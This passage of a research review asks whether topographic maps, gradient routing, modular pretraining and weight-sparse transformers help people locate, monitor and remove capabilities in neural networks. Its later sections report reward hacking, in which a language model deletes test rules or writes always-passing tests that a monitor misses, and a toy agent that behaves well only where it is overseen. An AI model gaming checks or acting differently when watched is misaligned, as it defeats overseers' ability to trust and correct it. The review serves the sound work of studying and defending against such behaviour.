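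An SAE that uses most of its dictionary at once doesn't give the sparse description that makes latents readable. In the separate analysis, the latents' average monosemanticity was only 0.021 to 0.026, equivalent to responding equally to about 90 of the 100 classes. The latents were far less selective than the units they were supposed to untangle. The spatial loss didn't make the latents noticeably clearer, but these SAEs were too poor for that result to mean much.

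The nine networks also differed in accuracy, which accounted for 72% of the variance in their number of active latents. After adjusting for accuracy, the three networks with the strongest loss had an average of 23 fewer active latents than expected, compared with a raw difference of 140. Two had 54 and 37 fewer, and the third had 21 more. This adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because the strong loss also lowered accuracy.

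The spatial loss also reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the layer's variance, from 167 to 142. An SAE may need fewer latents to describe a layer that varies in fewer directions, even if the layer's features are just as entangled. Ranka and colleagues reply that at $\alpha = 0.1$ the number of directions fell but the number of active latents rose. This shows that the two measures capture different things, but also that a stronger loss did not consistently reduce the number of active latents.

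### A map added to a trained model

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* tests interventions more directly, and on a much larger model. Its researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that accepts video, sound and text, and fine-tuned it into a topographic version called Topo-Omni. After each of its 100 layers, they inserted a step that maps the activations $a$ onto the shared sheet and back:

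$$s = Wa, \quad a' = W^+s$$

Here $s$ holds the activations of the units on the sheet. The matrix $W$ is trainable and starts close to the identity, so at first it barely changes the activations. Its pseudo-inverse $W^+$ reverses the mapping as far as possible.

For example, suppose $W$ maps two activations, 3 and 1, to their sum and difference. The sheet then holds 4 and 2, and $W^+$ maps these back to 3 and 1. Setting the first sheet unit to zero leaves 0 and 2, which $W^+$ maps to 1 and −1, so both of the original activations change. Each sheet unit is a direction in the model's activation space, and $W$ determines which direction.

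Training combined a correlation loss like *TopoLM*'s with self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself. The targets were captions that the unmodified Qwen model had written for 4,364 videos. This kept Topo-Omni's answers close to the original model's while the sheet became smoother.

On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%. A twin model fine-tuned without the spatial loss scored 43.7%, and the original model scored 43.4%. The differences were not significant.

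The design helps explain why adding the map reduced performance so little. If $W$ can be inverted, then $W^+Wa = a$, so training can make the sheet smoother by changing $W$ alone, without affecting what the next layer receives. The map would then redescribe the same activations without reorganizing the network. Training only $W$, with the rest of the model fixed, would show how much of the map can arise this way.

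### Driving and suppressing faces

The researchers used functional localizers to find Topo-Omni's units for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. For each category $c$, they computed the difference between the average activations for that category and for all the others:

$$v_c = \bar a_c - \bar a_{\text{other}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v_c$ to the selected units pushes them toward the category, and subtracting it pushes them away. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units toward faces, the model classified nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving units for the other categories had much weaker effects.

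Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part of the model reduced face identification to almost zero. The model still recognized bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification mostly intact.

This is good evidence that the model uses these units to recognize faces. It isn't evidence that the map made the intervention work, because the researchers report these interventions only for Topo-Omni, not its twin. The twin had about as many face-selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered over the sheet. Since the researchers picked units within a region by how selective they were, they could have picked the twin's units in much the same way. They acknowledge that localizers in non-topographic models "allow for similar ablations".

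The twin also matched the human brain about as well as Topo-Omni did. The response profiles of its selective units had an average correlation of 0.49 with those of the corresponding brain regions, compared with 0.51 for Topo-Omni.

Compactness matters for an electrode in the brain because it can reach only one small area at a time. But anyone with access to a model's activations can change any set of units, wherever they are.

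### Animals and landscapes

The researchers also used Topo-Omni to look for kinds of content that might have their own areas in the human brain. They divided 49 short videos into two-second segments and used a separate model to group the segments by meaning. To decide whether to split a group further, they computed how selectively each sheet unit responded to that group compared with all other segments, then took the median over all units.

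They compared the resulting groups with brain scans of 83 people who had watched the videos. Groups for animals and for natural landscapes each activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, mainly on the right side. The researchers believe nobody had described these areas before. A group for faces served as a check, although it did not activate exactly the usual face area.

The choice of groups did not depend on the map, because a median over all units is the same wherever the units are. The researchers could therefore have run the same search on the twin, and they acknowledge this when they mention a "non-topographic variant" as an alternative.

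It is also unclear whether the brain areas respond to the animals and landscapes themselves. All 135 animal segments came from one video, and all 105 landscape segments came from another, about mountain biking. The areas could instead respond to the music, camera work or mood of those two videos. Repeating the comparison with many videos would help separate these explanations. The researchers note that the finding comes from one dataset, and that nobody has tested whether the areas are needed for processing animals or landscapes.

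### Language units without a map

Researchers have carried out similar interventions in ordinary language models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) presented models with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They ranked the output units of every transformer block by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 of these units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

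Researchers set the most selective units in ten models to zero, then tested the models on grammar and language understanding. Silencing just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered performance, while silencing the same number of random units had little effect. With the top 1% silenced, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but with a random 1% silenced, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

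Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that these units may not form a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even small errors in them can ruin a model's output. If the localizer picked out such units, silencing them would do great damage whatever their role. The units in this experiment are coordinates of the residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues had found such extreme values.

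Some of the units the localizer selects may have large activations, which would make random units too weak a control. The localizer does not automatically favour such units, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. Comparing the selected units with random units whose activations are of similar size would address the concern. Replacing activations with their averages would usually do less unrelated damage than setting them to zero.

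Localizers have worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialized for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe. They found evidence of such units in only three of ten models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

In a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Silencing the top 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than silencing random ones. On a mathematics test, silencing the least active units did the most damage. Silencing units from the mathematics localizer also hurt theory-of-mind performance more than silencing units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

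This matters for topographic models because their regions are usually identified with localizers too. Even if a smooth patch of units responds to mathematics problems, the model might not use that patch to solve them.

### Choosing units by their effects

Another way to find important units is to estimate their effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six ordinary models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit in the feedforward layers, they estimated the effect of swapping its activation between the two problems:

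$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the unit's activations on the two problems, and $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If a unit's activation changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. This approximation lets researchers rank all units at once instead of patching them one by one.

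Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of units for each of 46 tasks, then replaced those units' activations while the model did the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of other kinds:

| Kind of task the units came from | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | below 0.5% |
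| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The effect on language was much more selective than in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiments, where models without their language units could no longer do any task that involved reading. The difference is probably due to the choice of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units from the residual stream, which every later layer reads, while Han and colleagues chose units inside feedforward layers for their effects on specific tasks. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set their units to zero, so the type of intervention is a less likely explanation.

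None of these models had spatial training, and the selected units were not neighbours on any grid. Interventions can evidently be selective even when the units are scattered. To support the claim that locality improves interventions, interventions on a topographic model would have to outperform this kind of method, not just the silencing of random units.

The results still depend on how researchers select units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports on units selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. Silencing the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but silencing the English units harmed English more than Chinese in only five. Selecting units with a different measure of importance changed which language had separable units and how separable they were.

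The number of units silenced also matters. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), silencing the most important 0.5% of units lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. When 5% of units were silenced, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the choice of units hardly mattered. This could be a problem for regions on a map, because a region includes every unit inside its boundary, relevant or not, and may need more units than a scattered set to have the same effect. That would make it a less precise target.

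### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would compare topographic and ordinary networks that are equally accurate, using regions that researchers choose before they intervene. It could work as follows:

1. Train ten or more networks of each kind and match their accuracy, for example by making the topographic ones slightly larger or training them for longer.
2. Arrange the units of each ordinary network on the same grid by similarity. Ranka and colleagues suggest a control of this kind, using a self-organizing map.
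3. Use one set of images to choose a contiguous region for each category in every network, and fix its boundaries.
4. On new images, silence or patch that region. Do the same to an equal number of the most selective units, wherever they are, and to random regions with similarly large activations.
5. Measure the effect on the chosen category and the damage to others, and treat each network, not each category, as one observation.

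If researchers match accuracy by making the networks larger, they should also include ordinary networks of that larger size, since size alone could change how cleanly categories separate.

If regions in the topographic networks turn out to be cleaner targets than regions in the rearranged ordinary networks, training for a map has a benefit that sorting units afterward can't provide. If both kinds of region work equally well, sorting is the better choice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. If scattered units in the ordinary networks work at least as well as any region, the map doesn't make a network easier to control, though it may still make it easier to look at.

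## Whether locality helps people oversee a model

An overseer would want a map of a model to help find where a capability lies, watch it in use, remove it, and notice when further training changes it. Overseers now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's actions and its written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). This weakening makes readings of a model's internals more valuable.

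Topographic training makes neighbouring units similar but doesn't let an overseer choose where each feature goes. Some other methods assign a capability to a chosen part of the network, and others limit how many connections each unit has. Neither kind produces a smooth map, but researchers have tested both more directly than topographic training for uses related to oversight.

### Choosing where a capability goes

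Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which data:

1. Reserve some units for a capability, such as knowledge of virology, and label some of the training data that teaches it.
2. Run every example through the whole network as usual.
3. When a labelled example produces an error, block the gradients that would update the other units in the chosen layers, so that mainly the reserved units learn from it.
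4. Let unlabelled examples update the whole network.
5. After training, delete the reserved units, then train briefly on ordinary data to repair any damage.

Ordinary training computes the gradient at each unit $v$ by adding up the gradients from the units $u$ that it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number $\alpha$, which can differ from one example to the next:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

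When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks learning along that connection.

For example, suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, A and B, and the right answer for one kind of input is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update moves a weight by half the remaining error. In ordinary training, one example moves both weights to 0.5, so deleting B leaves half the answer. If labelled examples update only B, training goes differently:

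| Example | Error before the update | A afterward | B afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Deleting B now leaves only 0.125. The unlabelled example could update A, but B had already removed most of the error, so A had little left to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It depends on B learning early enough. If the unlabelled example had come first, A would have reached 0.5.

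Absorption also seems to happen with related material. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in 13 layers. The coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Adding one number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

To test removal, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. They mainly compared gradient routing with data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, because a model trained on filtered data still learns from the forest stories that the filter misses. But gradient routing also made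 the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

Deletion was much less precise in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal was selective only after they repaired the model with a little ordinary training. After they then retrained it on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

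### When labels are missing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this damage with a method called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved part |
| Labelled as harmless | All but the reserved part | All but the reserved part |
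| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

Training the network on harmless data with the reserved part turned off prepares it for that part's deletion. The method also blocks updates to the weights instead of gradients at the units. Blocking gradients disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some weights outside the reserved part learn from unwanted data.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward units. To imitate a poor classifier, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

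$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. With gradient masking, it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though these models are all tiny by current standards.

The next test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic. At any given level of general performance, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Gradient masking needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

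To check for hidden remnants, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it was as good at the subject as an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal representations of unwanted material, evidently left much of the knowledge in place. Some of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly worse general performance. When the researchers compared the masked model with filtered models of equal general performance, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared late in retraining.

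These experiments measured how well models predict text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities. Even after removal, someone can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to every feedforward block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer could then, for example, keep the virology module on for vetted researchers and switch it off for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, while filtering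 needs a separate run for each combination.

The researchers scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict a subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above zero, because much of any paper is general language.

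When all the data was labeled, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. With only half the data labeled, removing modules from an 800-million-parameter model gave a score of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The gap between an ordinary model and one without the module grew with model size, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

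Small adapters trained separately on top of a fixed model achieved this separation about as well as routing when labels were complete. They did worse when labels were missing or when several adapters were active at once.

### Removing a behaviour

Topics such as virology are fairly easy to label, but overseers are often more worried about behaviour that a model has learned to hide from them. Cloud and colleagues built a toy version of this problem, in which an agent on a five-by-five grid should go to diamonds and avoid ghosts. In some episodes, but not all, the reward depended on which of the two the agent reached. The agent was told which squares were under oversight. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts under oversight and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. The researchers then routed the two behaviours to separate parts of the network and used only the diamond part to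 steer the agent. With labels for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to solve arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution in code and a test of that solution. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. Their monitor could detect only the first cheat.

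When the researchers penalized cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped using tests that always pass but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

Ward and colleagues instead gave the model two sets of extra units. Detected cheats still earned their reward but updated only one set, which they deleted after training. Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterward, it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they let both sets learn from everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the result depended on routing the detected cheats to one set.

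Undetectable cheats never became common during training in this experiment, so it does not show that the deleted units had captured them. The model already earned the full reward with tests that always pass, so it had little to gain from other methods. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor did not detect "indeed". In some of these tasks, undetectable cheats continued throughout training, and deleting the units still removed most of them. However, part of the training in these tasks also penalized detected cheats.

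The largest test used Qwen3-32B, which was trained on recordings of other models' coding work. Half the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the differences between methods were unclear. The researchers trained only one model per method.

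The method sometimes fails because a model learns only to cheat, leaving no honest behaviour to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the units that researchers delete, and the method fails if undetected cheats have too little in common with the detected ones.

### Short circuits

A network can also be local in its wiring, with each unit connected to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The units in these models have no positions on a grid.

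For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (units or similar components) and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the quotation should close.

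Understanding a circuit can also help people predict when a model will fail. In another task, the model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and both it and ordinary models of similar ability did.

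It is less certain that the circuits show how the full model works. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms the main results but gives evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. A search through many possible circuits could find one that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test. A separate study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights have understandable roles on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

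The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same limit. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

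They suggest instead training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at every layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type.

### The four tasks compared

The table shows what researchers have measured for each approach and what they have only suggested:

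| Task | Topographic training | Gradient routing and its successors | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a capability | Measured for categories such as faces | Location chosen in advance; measured for labelled subjects and cheating | Measured for simple coding tasks |
| Watch it in use | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Remove it | Measured for faces and other visual categories | Measured in models of up to 32 billion parameters | Measured for simple coding tasks |
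| Notice changes | No test | No test | No test |

Neither the interventions on Topo-Omni nor Ranka and colleagues' patching experiment showed that the map itself helped with oversight, so the entries for topographic training are weaker evidence than they seem.

Cloud and colleagues propose treating strong activity in the reserved units as a warning that the model is using the capability. Absorption helps with removal but could be a problem here, because units that respond to Oregon as well as California will cause false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of dangerous requests but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. Topographic activation maps could display the same activity as a picture, but that wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms.

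### What a map can miss

A localizer can find regions only for the differences researchers choose to test. Comparing faces with objects will not reveal a region for deceiving users. To find one, researchers would need examples of the model deceiving and not deceiving users, so they would already have to recognize some of its deception. The two sets of examples would also have to match in other ways. If only the deceptive examples came from prompts that mention lying, for instance, the localizer might find units that respond to the word "lie". A localizer that selects the top 1% of units also always returns a region, even if the capability doesn't have one.

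Gradient routing also needs labelled examples of a behaviour, though Ward and colleagues' results suggest that the labels need not cover every form of it. None of the methods here would reveal a behaviour that nobody had suspected.

A region that matters for a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Suppose a behaviour requires a signal of 2, and two regions each contribute 1. Deleting either region stops the behaviour, so either could be mistaken for the behaviour's only location. If the behaviour requires a signal of 1, deleting either region changes nothing, and the test misses both. Shilov and colleagues retrained after deletion, which is a useful check because a model that still has most of a capability should recover it quickly. The experiments on topographic networks have not included a comparable check.

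A map may also go out of date. If a developer fine-tunes a topographic network without the spatial loss, nothing in the training objective keeps neighbouring units alike. Deb and colleagues did not fine-tune the layers that held the maps, so they didn't test whether a map survives. Keeping the spatial loss during fine-tuning would keep neighbouring units alike, but the meaning of each region could still change. An overseer would have to repeat the localizers after every round of training.

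Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training in following instructions would strengthen or erode the separation between removable modules. The part of a network that new data would change most might serve as a warning sign. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model, even unlabeled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved part than in the rest. But Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory experiments, so this sign may not be reliable in general.

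None of these experiments tested deception itself. The closest case was reward hacking, where the researchers knew what the cheats were and how to count them. In a harder test, one team would train a model to deceive in a particular way, and another team would look for the behaviour without knowing what it is. Gao and colleagues name deception as a possible target for their paired sparse models, but so far they have tested those models only on closing quotation marks and on whether a line of code should end in a colon.
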